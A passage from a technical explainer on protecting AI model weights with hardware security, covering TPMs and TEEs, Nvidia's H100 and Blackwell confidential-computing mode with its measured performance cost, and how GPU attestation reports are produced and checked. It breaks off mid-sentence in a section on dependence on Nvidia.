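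| Resistance to physical attack | Keys stay inside the chip, but a discrete TPM's bus is exposed | Good against theft of memory modules, weak against interference with a running machine |
| Code that must be trusted | Little for its own keys; the whole boot chain and kernel if the report decides who gets the data | CPU microcode and TEE firmware, plus one program (SGX) or a guest operating system (TDX, SEV-SNP) |

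Several of these differences follow from where each component sits. A TPM has permanent memory but is slow, which suits it to keeping keys for years. A TEE runs on the main processor, so it can run a large program, but its working memory does not survive a restart. SGX compensates by deriving keys from secrets fused into the processor. Johnson and colleagues say that Intel keeps a copy of the fused secret behind each processor's attestation identity, which it needs to issue certificates. Customers must therefore trust Intel's record-keeping as well as its chips. Apple designed its root key so that no such copy exists.

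A TPM's signed report relies on hashes supplied by the boot software. In SGX, the CPU itself computes a hash of the program (the launch measurement) as the program is loaded, so a corrupted operating system cannot misreport it. The tradeoff is that an enclave's signed report identifies the protected program or virtual machine but gives almost no information about the rest of the host's software.

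Whether a TPM or a TEE involves less trusted code depends on what is counted. As a component, the TPM is clearly smaller, with a short list of commands and no processor shared with an attacker, while a TEE relies on one of the most complicated chips in the machine. Costan and Devadas instead count the code that must behave correctly for a user's data to stay safe, which puts the TPM behind. A TPM-based design requires trusting all the software on the computer, because the TPM isolates none of it. SGX requires trusting the protected program and a few special enclaves from Intel. A confidential virtual machine falls between the two, since it excludes the host's software but includes an entire guest operating system. For a developer protecting model weights, the code that could leak them therefore matters more than the size of the security component.

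### Hard cases

A TPM is a set of functions and a TEE is a place to run code, so a firmware TPM can run inside a TEE. Many phones do this with Arm's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal world and a secure world. Software on the phone uses the firmware TPM like an ordinary one and can send it only TPM commands. The TPM's keys are safe only if the rest of the secure world is, because all of its firmware, operating system and applications are trusted code, according to Costan and Devadas.

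Placing a virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine stops the host administrator from copying its keys, but malware in the customer's own kernel might still copy them. SEV-SNP allows several privilege levels within one virtual machine, so the virtual TPM can run at a level the kernel cannot reach. To show the customer that the virtual TPM is the right one, the TEE's signed report commonly includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key, which ties the virtual TPM's quotes to the CPU maker's certificate. A flaw in the TEE would therefore undermine the virtual TPM too.

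Microsoft's Pluton is a security processor that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build into some of their PC chips. It can serve as the computer's TPM, and because it sits on the same chip as the CPU, there is no external bus for an attacker to tap. *Hardware Root-of-Trust implementations in Trusted Execution Environments* (Ali, Omar and colleagues, 2023) compares the root of trust in Pluton with those in SGX, SEV, TrustZone and others, but TEEs and TPMs both need a root of trust, so the comparison does not imply that Pluton is a TEE. PC owners cannot load their own programs into Pluton, so for a customer who wants to protect a workload, it belongs with TPMs and Apple's Secure Enclave.

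An accelerator can have a security processor without offering a TEE. The security processor typically checks the card's firmware, holds a device key and signs reports, while the model runs on the accelerator's main cores. It fits Wong's description of TPM-like chips built as coprocessors, although it need not follow the TPM standard. If the accelerator does offer a TEE, the security processor helps to set it up, much as AMD's does for SEV-SNP. A buyer who reads "hardware root of trust" on a data sheet therefore still does not know whether the host can read the weights in the card's memory.

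### Using both

A data centre can use both technologies on one server. The provider checks the physical TPM's record before letting the server join the fleet. The customer's confidential virtual machine then keeps the provider's staff out of its memory, and a virtual TPM inside it holds the key to the customer's encrypted disk.

Whether a TPM or a TEE is stronger depends on the attacker. A TEE is much stronger against an administrator who wants to read the weights from memory. If a thief takes the disks from a server, a disk key sealed in the server's TPM keeps them unreadable, while memory encryption doesn't help. Malware that gets into the developer's own virtual machine is already inside the TEE and can read the weights as easily as the legitimate program can. A TPM at least stops that malware from copying the long-term keys out, although the malware may be able to use them while it is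 there.

Someone who can attach equipment to a running server threatens both the TPM, through its bus, and the secure enclave, through the memory bus. Intel advises customers concerned about such attacks to find out how well the machine is physically protected, and notes that an owner can use certificates to show which machines it controls. This advice is reasonable for a developer who trusts the physical security of the provider's building, but it does not help a government that suspects the owner.

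## How AI accelerators isolate code and data

A confidential virtual machine protects model weights inside the CPU and in main memory. To run the model, the CPU has to send the weights to an accelerator, usually over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a server's processor and its add-in cards. The CPU's access checks and memory encryption stop at that link. Devices normally read main memory without involving the CPU's cores, but a CPU TEE treats them as untrusted and keeps them out of the virtual machine's private memory.

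This restriction causes little trouble for a disk or a network card, because the device never needs to read the contents of the files it handles. The virtual machine encrypts a file and copies the result to memory that it shares with the host, and the device collects it there. An accelerator has to do arithmetic on the contents, so it must be able to read them. It therefore needs a protected area of its own, and it needs to share keys with the virtual machine so that nobody else can read the traffic between them. Earlier research cited in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed AI models by listening on a machine's memory and PCIe buses.

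Nvidia's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first GPU sold with this kind of protection. Nvidia publishes only an outline of how the protection works, but Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together much of the rest from patents, open-source drivers and experiments.

### Nvidia's design, from power-on to a running job

The idea came from film playback, for which Nvidia's GPUs already had a protected region of memory to hold decoded Hollywood films. Any part of the chip that read from this region, except the circuit that drives the screen, was blocked from writing outside it. On the Ampere generation, Nvidia's engineers used a similar region to keep a customer's data secret, but they could not hide the code or detect changes to the code or the data. According to Nvidia, the Turing and Ampere generations also added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old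 firmware and countermeasures against deliberately induced faults. Hopper added a root of trust on the chip and measured boot.

Confidential mode requires a CPU TEE such as TDX or SEV-SNP. The hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine, and Nvidia's driver runs inside that machine. The driver fully controls the GPU's settings, so a flaw in the CPU's TEE, such as the one Schlüter and Shinde found in SEV-SNP, also endangers the data on the GPU.

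Four parts of the GPU do most of the security work:

| Part | Work in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the firmware of the GSP |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU, agrees on keys with the driver and exchanges encrypted commands with it |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory |
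| Copy engines | Move data in and out of the GPU, with encryption |

The path from power-on to a running job has six steps:

1. The operator sets a flag on the card that selects confidential mode, then resets the GPU. The reset wipes the GPU's memory.
2. Read-only code in the FSP checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. On boards that have a separate security chip, that chip checks it too.
3. The driver supplies the GSP's firmware, which comes bundled with the driver. The FSP checks Nvidia's signature on a small first stage, and that stage checks the rest. The files pass through memory that the host can alter, but an altered file fails the check.
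4. The GPU closes off a protected region of its memory and starts filtering the host's access to its controls.
5. The driver and the GSP agree on a secret and derive encryption keys from it.
6. The driver obtains a signed report of the GPU's identity and firmware. If the verifier accepts it, the user marks the GPU as ready and programs can run.

The protected region in step 4 takes up most of the GPU's memory. Once a computing core has used the region, the hardware blocks that core from accessing memory outside it, and any attempt causes an error. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it on the way. Code and data inside the region are unencrypted, so the cores can work on them at full speed.

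The filter covers the GPU's *control registers*, small storage locations that configure the chip and report its state. In ordinary mode, a host administrator can read and change these registers and read the GPU's memory, including a customer's weights. In confidential mode, the filter hides most registers and all of the protected region. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), the GPU also turns off its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. The server's management controller can still read basic information about the card's health.

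Step 5 uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure connections. The driver and the GSP each pick a random number and send the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own number with the value it received to compute the same master secret. Someone who records the exchange cannot work out the secret. The certificates and the report in step 6 are still needed to prove that the other end is a real GPU, because the exchange alone does not prove this.

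On an H100, the master secret yields 44 keys. The GSP and SEC2 use six each. The other 32 are split evenly among eight copy engines. Each engine has two keys for the operating system's driver and two for the user's programs, one for each direction of data transfer.

To send weights to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts them and places them in a *bounce buffer*, ordinary memory that the host can also read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return by the reverse process.

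The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a check value to each message so that the receiver can detect changes. It also mixes in a counter that goes up with every message, so repeated data looks different each time, unlike in the CPU's main memory, where encryption is deterministic. Each end keeps its own count, so if an attacker resends an old message, the counters don't match and the check fails.

### What the IBM and Ohio State study found

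Gu and colleagues tested this design on a server with two AMD EPYC processors, SEV-SNP and eight H100s. The server did not support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine. They modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to log what passed through them and dumped the shared memory to find out what an attacker on the host would see.

They tested the filter with a program that acted as a hostile host. It read the GPU's whole 16-megabyte register window as four-byte fields, about 4.2 million in all. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a nonzero value, 80.25% returned an error and the rest returned zero. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error and 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, still returned a nonzero value.

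The filter clearly hides a great deal, but a zero can mean that a register is hidden, doesn't exist or holds zero, and the scan cannot distinguish these cases. The scan also tested only reading, so it doesn't show which registers a host could change. Nvidia doesn't publish what the 1,042 fields do. The host needs some access to manage the card, and the study asks Nvidia to explain why each field needs to stay open.

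Data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU along six paths, each with its own software:

| Path | Protected | Exposed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and memory addresses |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing that may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents | A pointer that moves when an error occurs |
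| Automatic movement of memory between CPU and GPU | Contents and most control data | Queue positions and completion signals of the SEC2 channel used for set-up |
| Commands to wipe memory | Signed against alteration | The commands themselves and their completion signals |
| Users' programs and data | Probably encrypted, but not confirmed | Software too closed to inspect |

The most serious exposure is in the first path. An attacker on the host cannot read or forge a command, but can see when the driver sends one. The attacker can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU repeat commands, skip them or run them out of order. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity and do not report using it to recover weights or prompts.

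Similarly, SEC2 rejects altered commands, but nothing protects the signal it sends when it has finished wiping memory. In principle, a forged signal could make the driver treat memory as clean when it was not. The study attributes the weakness to SEC2's inability to encrypt, but found no explanation for why Nvidia built it that way.

For a developer, the last row of the table matters most, since the weights and prompts travel on that path. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its GPUs, handles these transfers in closed-source code, so the study observed CUDA collecting the right keys but had to infer how CUDA used them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) partly fills this gap with a later test on newer hardware. While a GPU sent back 8.25 gibibytes of data, the test counted 17,505 calls to the decryption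 software on the CPU, covering 8.44 gibibytes, about what one would expect if the GPU encrypted all of the data.

Several questions about the chip's internals also remained open. According to an Nvidia talk, the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces attestation reports, but the company's patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because users have to trust both processors. They could not observe how the GSP starts SEC2 because that happens entirely inside the GPU. They reported their security findings to Nvidia.

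The study found that the contents it could check were encrypted, and that the leaks were in the coordination data around them. Much of Nvidia's driver software was written before confidential mode, when the host was trusted, and Nvidia has had to update it one path at a time.

### Hopper, Blackwell and the next generation

Large models need several GPUs, and Hopper protects multi-GPU workloads poorly. Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a much faster connection than PCIe. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted to preserve performance. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it also works only on servers with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches, and all eight GPUs must be assigned to the same virtual machine.

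A developer with 140 gigabytes of weights would therefore have to rent eight H100s to use two of them in this mode. The intermediate results for every question would also cross the NVLink switches unencrypted. The host's software cannot read them there, but someone who can tap those connections could.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink and lets a virtual machine use up to eight GPUs. It also has more memory per card. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200, so the same weights would fit on one card and not need to cross NVLink.

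Blackwell also has hardware for a more direct connection to the CPU. With the *TEE Device Interface Security Protocol* (TDISP), a virtual machine checks a device before admitting it to its TEE. The device can then read the machine's private memory. A companion standard encrypts the PCIe link. Together they remove the bounce buffer and the copying it requires. They would also make it harder for a programmer to leave data unprotected by mistake, because the hardware would encrypt everything on the link.

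This feature has been slow to reach users. It needs support from the CPU, the GPU, their firmware and drivers, and any switch between them. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of Nvidia's Linux driver still sent all data through bounce buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system, which used a later driver. A buyer who sees TDISP on a Blackwell data sheet should therefore ask whether a particular server can use it.

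Accounts differ on whether Nvidia encrypts the memory next to the processor. An H100 keeps its data in high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor. Nvidia leaves this memory unencrypted, on the grounds that common tools such as interposers cannot get between the memory and the processor. For Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted "in GPU memory" as well as on the links. However, they measured speed and assumed that the security guarantees hold.

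Nvidia's white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur) does not make clear whether Blackwell encrypts its on-package memory. It describes encryption on PCIe and NVLink but not of that memory. One sentence mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but it also covers Hopper, whose on-package memory is unencrypted, so it is weak evidence about Blackwell. Until Nvidia publishes something clearer, it is safer to assume that an attacker with the equipment to open a Blackwell package can read the weights inside. Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks on both Hopper and Blackwell.

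Nvidia presented its next platform, Vera Rubin, in January 2026. The company says the platform extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and covers the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between them.

### The cost in speed

Encryption and extra checks take time, and customers who would need many more GPUs to compensate may decide not to use them. Four sets of benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare performance with confidential mode on and off. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) comes from ETH Zurich, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) comes from Mozilla's Anonym. The other two, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* and a study by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, come from companies with a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown.

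In the table, a *token* is a piece of text about the size of a short word, and throughput is the number of tokens produced per second.

| Test | Hardware and model | Load | Throughput lost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama 2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15% | 22% to first token |
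| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17% | 28% to first token |
| Nvidia | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% | 0.9–8.1% per token |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% | 58% to first token, at 64 requests |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% | – |
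| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 32 requests at once | About 3% | – |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 32 requests at once | 14% | – |

Wang and colleagues report larger throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the lower, confidential throughput. The percentages in the table are relative to ordinary throughput so that the rows are comparable.

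Asad and Grunseid traced most of the single-GPU slowdown to how often the CPU has to submit an instruction to the GPU. The arithmetic runs at nearly the same speed in both modes, so it explains little of the range from under 1% to 39%. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 microseconds more. One popular program for running language models made about 185 submissions for each round of tokens, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds, close to the 2.28 they measured. Recording the whole sequence once and submitting it as a single instruction removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

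The losses of 34 to 39% instead came mainly from copying tokens back to the CPU. The software normally copies each finished token while the GPU works on the next one, but confidential mode forced it to wait for the copy, which left the GPU idle. Moving the copying to a worker thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program, let the GPU keep working during the copy. Nvidia lists the same change among its improvements, but the frameworks that most people install did not yet include it when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests.

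Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs limits performance in a way that software cannot remove. It reduced bandwidth by 11 to 18% and raised the latency of small messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The effect on users depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. Processing a prompt requires much more communication than generating the answer, so the loss of speed fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to between 1 and 4% for answers of 2,048. Running the same model on four B200s instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed. Training needs constant communication and was 11 to 13% slower in most tests, or 24% slower with a more compact number format.

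Loading a model also takes longer in confidential mode. In one test on the B200, data moved to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 in ordinary mode. At those rates, the developer's 140 gigabytes would take 40 seconds to load instead of about three. The delay would matter for a service that keeps switching models, but hardly matters for one that loads its model once and runs for weeks.

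The H100 results are harder to explain, because Wang and colleagues measured two to four times the throughput loss that Chrapek and colleagues did on the same type of GPU. Wang's team did not measure which steps took the extra time, so the cause could be software that a patch would fix. They also found that the larger model reached its maximum load at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 without it. They suggest setting aside 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point, which seems prudent for anyone who has not tested their own model and software. On Blackwell, the two vendors' results agree fairly well, and a loss of a few percent looks realistic for well-configured software. Nvidia's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the top of its own table, where the lowest figure is 92.5%.

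### Designs from other makers

*SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (2026) surveys 51 proposed designs for protecting accelerators and sorts them by whether the controlling component is on the CPU's side, on the accelerator's side or split between the two. The H100 belongs to the accelerator group. Designs on the CPU's side are easier to update and can protect older accelerators, but they depend on the CPU's isolation features, some of which are too coarse for an accelerator's memory. Many of the surveyed designs leave memory unencrypted, so they cannot resist physical attacks.

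Few of these designs have moved beyond research. Forty-three of the 51 support only one type of accelerator, and 12 have public source code. Only four come from industry: the H100, AMD's SEV-TIO, Intel's TDX Connect and Arm's RME-DA. The last three build on TDISP and describe how a CPU admits a protected device.

SEV-TIO explains how a virtual machine on an AMD CPU checks a device and lets it read private memory, but not what a particular AMD accelerator does with the data afterwards. A buyer would also need to know, for instance, whether that accelerator has a protected region like the H100's and which registers it leaves open to the host.

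Google rents out H100s attached to confidential virtual machines, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests on one. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs in what it calls a sealed environment. Google says its staff cannot read users' data there. The service protects people who send questions to Google's models, but it does not let developers rent TPUs and keep their model weights secret from Google.

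AWS relies on its Nitro System, which moves networking, storage and server management onto separate hardware that AWS designed. The servers that hold its Trainium accelerators use Nitro, and AWS says Nitro gives its staff no way to log in to a host or read a customer's memory. That assurance comes from the company that runs the data centre, whereas a customer who rents an H100 can check a report signed with a key from a separate manufacturer.

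Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests too large for a phone or laptop. The servers use Apple's own chips and start only signed software. A user's device encrypts each request for servers whose software measurements appear in a public log. Apple says that the servers have no remote login, that they delete the data after replying, and that it publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Anyone who changed the software would therefore have to add its new measurements to the public log, or break the hardware that reports them, before the servers could read users' requests.

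Unlike Nvidia's approach, Apple's requires users to trust the server's operating system, which can read their requests. Apple therefore limits what that system can do and lets the user's device check which version is running. The CPU and GPU in an Apple chip share one pool of memory, so requests do not cross a PCIe link between them. The arrangement suits a company that writes all the software on the server, but it would not suit a cloud provider whose customers run their own software.

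Outsiders cannot easily test these in-house systems in the way the H100 was tested by Gu and colleagues, whose register scan required control of the host. Google, AWS and Apple operate these servers themselves. Researchers can read what the companies publish and, in Apple's case, examine the software, but they have little direct evidence about how the hardware behaves.

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project in 2022. Caliptra checks and measures a chip's firmware as the chip starts, uses DICE to derive keys from the measurements, and signs reports. Anyone can read its circuit description and firmware, which makes it easier to examine than Nvidia's FSP and SEC2. Gu and colleagues had to use patents and a conference talk to infer how those two divide their work.

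Caliptra can provide a signed statement about the chip's firmware, but the remote party still has to decide whether to believe it. Caliptra's design is public, but publishing it does not show that a factory built the chip according to it. Caliptra also does not encrypt memory, filter the host's access or protect data on a link, so an accelerator that includes it may still let the host read a customer's weights.

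## How an accelerator proves what it is running

Before the developer sends its 140 gigabytes of weights to two rented GPUs, it wants evidence that both cards are genuine and run the firmware it expects. Each card's security processor can sign a report on these points. The developer also needs to know what a correct card's report should contain, and it has to decide whether the reports it receives are good enough to release the weights.

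### The parties to an attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) wrote *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The paper provides a common vocabulary for this process that applies to any kind of device. In one example, which resembles the developer's problem, a manufacturer wants to stop its customers from copying a machine-learning model, so its server releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy, only to devices that pass a remote check.

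| Role | What it does | For a rented Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces *evidence*, a set of claims about itself | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly | Nvidia, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that a correct device should report | Nvidia |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | Software on the rented machine, or a service run by Nvidia or Intel |
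| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The developer's server, which holds the key to the encrypted weights |

The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy. A verifier might find that a GPU's firmware is genuine, but the developer relying on that result might still reject the GPU because the firmware is old.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the *passport model*, the rented machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to the developer. In the *background-check model*, the machine sends its evidence to the developer, who forwards it to the verifier. In both models, the developer starts by assuming that the machine does not comply, so it withholds its weights if the verifier is offline.

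### A signing key that depends on the firmware

The GPU needs a signing key that nobody else holds and that an attacker cannot keep using after replacing the firmware. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), the standard that Caliptra uses, meets this need by computing the key partly from the firmware.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives each chip its own secret, the *unique device secret* (UDS). After a reset, trusted start-up code hashes the first piece of firmware that will run and computes

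CDI = H(UDS || H(firmware))

where CDI stands for *compound device identifier*. The manufacturer may instead use HMAC, a hash function that takes a key, with the UDS as the key. This protects the UDS better. The start-up code then blocks access to the UDS, passes the CDI to the firmware and starts it.

With the three-digit hash function from the TPM example, which keeps the remainder after division by 997, a chip with the secret 350 and firmware that hashes to 214 gets a CDI of 267. If the firmware is changed and hashes to 215, the CDI becomes 268. A second chip with the secret 351 and the original firmware gets 270. With a real hash function, the results would show no pattern, and nobody could work back from them to the secret. Malware that replaces the firmware therefore gets a new CDI and cannot compute the old one.

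Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes how to turn these values into signing keys. The start-up code derives one key pair from the UDS and another from the CDI. It uses the first private key to sign a certificate for the second public key, then erases the first private key. The certificate includes measurements of the firmware. The firmware can repeat the procedure for the next piece of software, using its own CDI in place of the UDS. This builds a chain with one certificate for each layer. The manufacturer certifies the first public key in the factory.

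Malware would get a valid certificate too, because the start-up code signs one for whatever firmware it finds. The verifier can still catch the malware, because the certificate contains the malware's measurement and not the approved one.

A legitimate security patch also changes the CDI. This is useful for attestation, because an unpatched chip cannot pass as a patched one. But data encrypted with a key derived from the old CDI becomes unreadable after the update, as can happen with a TPM's sealed secrets. Google's profile therefore allows a second value for encrypting data, computed only from inputs that normally stay the same across updates, such as the keys the chip uses to verify signed firmware.

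DICE does not measure its own start-up code. Some manufacturers can update that code after the chip leaves the factory, and the CDI normally stays the same when they do. The Trusted Computing Group says customers must trust the protections around such updates.

### One GPU report, from request to decision

Gu and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the H100, which mixes a fused secret with firmware measurements to derive its attestation key. They worked out the reporting process by intercepting functions in Nvidia's driver and verification software. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process for a single Blackwell GPU is identical.

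The verifier chooses a fresh 32-byte random number, or *nonce*, which the GPU must include in its report. As with a TPM quote, this stops the host from presenting an old report.

The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU. The *attestation certificate* covers the key that signs the report, and the chip signs this certificate with a permanent device identity key. The *device identity certificate* shows that the permanent key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. The three certificates above them in the chain, Nvidia's provisioner, model and root certificates, come from the driver. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

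The verifier then asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It sends another random number with the request, so the host cannot replay an answer from before a revocation. In a sample result that Intel (2026) publishes for its own verification service, the certificate chain for the GPU's report expires on 31 December 9999, so in practice only revocation can end trust in a chip whose key has leaked.

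The verifier uses the attestation certificate to check the report's signature and confirms that the random number is the one it sent. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of what each check covers.

The report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also lists the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier uses these versions to download one file of reference values for the driver and another for the VBIOS. Nvidia signs both files, and the verifier checks their signatures and certificates before using them. It then compares each record with the values the files allow. If both files contain an active value for the same record, the verifier reports a conflict.

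The attestation result lists separate findings, and the developer writes rules about them. Intel's sample rules require that every measurement matched, that secure boot was on, and that each GPU is a particular model with a particular driver version. The result also shows whether the GPU's debugging features are enabled, and a developer with valuable weights should require that they are off. If the findings satisfy the rules, the developer's server releases the key to the weights.

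### One card that fails

Intel also publishes a sample with two Blackwell GPUs. The first passes every check. The second has valid certificates, a correct signature and the right random number, but its measurements do not match, and neither reference file is the right version for it. The result for the second GPU is "comparison-fail", and the result for the pair is false.

If the developer's rule requires the whole group to pass, its server withholds the key and neither card receives the weights. Intel suggests that the relying party review each GPU's findings and decide whether to use it, quarantine it or take it offline. With 80-gigabyte H100s, the developer would have to wait for another card. With B200s, it could request a new check on the good card alone, since one card can hold all the weights.

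A mismatch could result from an attack, a careless update or the wrong reference file. The valid signature suggests that a real GPU reported the values, but finding out why they differ may take some work. An early version of Nvidia's remote service could list the records that differed, with their reported and expected values, while the list of findings for version 3 gives only success or failure for the comparison.

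Nvidia can also revoke old drivers and firmware so that they fail attestation. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a revoked driver or VBIOS is no longer usable and that users must switch to a version that is not revoked. Revocation can catch flawed old versions that secure boot still accepts, but only if someone requests an attestation report and acts on the result.

### Who runs the check

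Nvidia's software kit lets a customer verify a GPU locally or send the evidence to Nvidia's remote service, which returns a signed result. By default, a local check still needs current information from Nvidia. The kit can read reference values from files on disk instead, but revocation is harder to check offline because a certificate may have been revoked after the last response was saved.

A local verifier usually runs inside the confidential virtual machine that will use the GPU. A remote developer can trust the verifier's "pass" only after confirming, with a report from the CPU's TEE, that nobody altered the verifier.

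Intel's Trust Authority service combines the two checks:

1. Intel's client software collects one set of evidence from the TDX virtual machine and another from the GPU's driver. A single request can cover up to eight GPUs.
2. Intel checks the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.
3. Nvidia checks the GPU's evidence and returns a signed result.
4. Intel checks Nvidia's signature, places Nvidia's findings inside its own result and signs the whole.

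The developer then has one document to check, which is valid for 300 seconds in Intel's combined sample. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result, and if there is a long delay, the random number can expire before the check finishes. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier in place of step 2, but it still depends on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status.

In servers that link several H100s, the GPUs exchange data through NVLink switches, so attestation has to cover the switches as well as the GPUs. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* covers both, and checks that the connections between them match the expected layout.

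Whoever runs the verifier learns a good deal about the machine. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows a machine has weak firmware can target it more effectively, so the machine should send its evidence only to a trusted verifier.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that a key certified by Nvidia signed a particular set of measurements after the verifier chose its random number. If no one has extracted the key from the chip, the report is good evidence that a real GPU started with the listed firmware, though customers may easily assume it proves more.

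**Flaws in approved software.** Matching a reference value shows that the firmware is the version Nvidia published, but that version may have bugs. In Intel's combined sample, which is properly signed, both GPUs pass, but the CPU's part of the result has the status "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. A developer who checked only the GPU result would send its weights to a machine whose CPU maker considers it out of date.

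**Changes after measurement.** As with a TPM quote, the random number shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. Birkholz and colleagues add that the device's state may change immediately after it signs. Frequent requests shorten the time since the last signature, but the measurements stay old unless the device measures itself again.

The word "driver" in Nvidia's reference files is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that the GPU still passed attestation with a modified kernel driver loaded. A reply explained that these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. This is a serious gap for anyone who checks only the GPU, because the driver holds the keys that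 encrypt traffic to it. The CPU's report has to cover the driver, for instance through a measurement of the virtual machine's disk image.

Nvidia's list of findings has no entry for the user's program or model, and the report doesn't include the GPU's location. A developer can have the virtual machine hash the model file and add the hash to its boot record. That would identify the file, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves.

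Anyone who buys an H100 can produce a valid report with it, including someone who wants to steal weights, so a valid report alone doesn't show that a GPU has permission to receive them. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a company network, which should admit only the company's own laptops rather than every healthy laptop of a certain brand. Nvidia's result includes an identifier for each GPU, so a developer could ask the provider for a list of its cards and reject any others.

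The attestation report must come from the GPU that does the work. Suppose a host has one GPU in confidential mode and another with altered firmware. If the host can present the first GPU's report while sending the weights to the second, every check described so far will succeed. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes. Researchers have already exploited the lack of such a link by borrowing a genuine GPU's report.

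The GPU could link its report to the encrypted session by signing a value from the session's key exchange with the same key that signs the report. The verifier could then tell that the chip that signed the report is at the other end of the session. Nvidia's list of findings contains the random number and the GPU's identifier but nothing that identifies a session. An outsider must therefore rely on the driver to fetch the report from the same GPU that receives the data, and only the CPU's report can show that the driver is unmodified.

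Intel's combined result helps because it covers the virtual machine in which the driver normally runs. But Intel collects the two sets of evidence separately and allows the GPU to be on a different server, so its signature shows that the virtual machine and the GPU both passed, not that they are connected. Nvidia's list does include an optional entry that identifies the physical links between GPUs and switches, and a verifier can compare these with the switches' own reports.

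### Dependence on the maker

Nvidia runs the remote verification service, the service that publishes reference values and the service that answers questions about revocation. It also owns the root certificate. A mistake, a break-in or a government order at Nvidia could therefore affect attestation in several ways:

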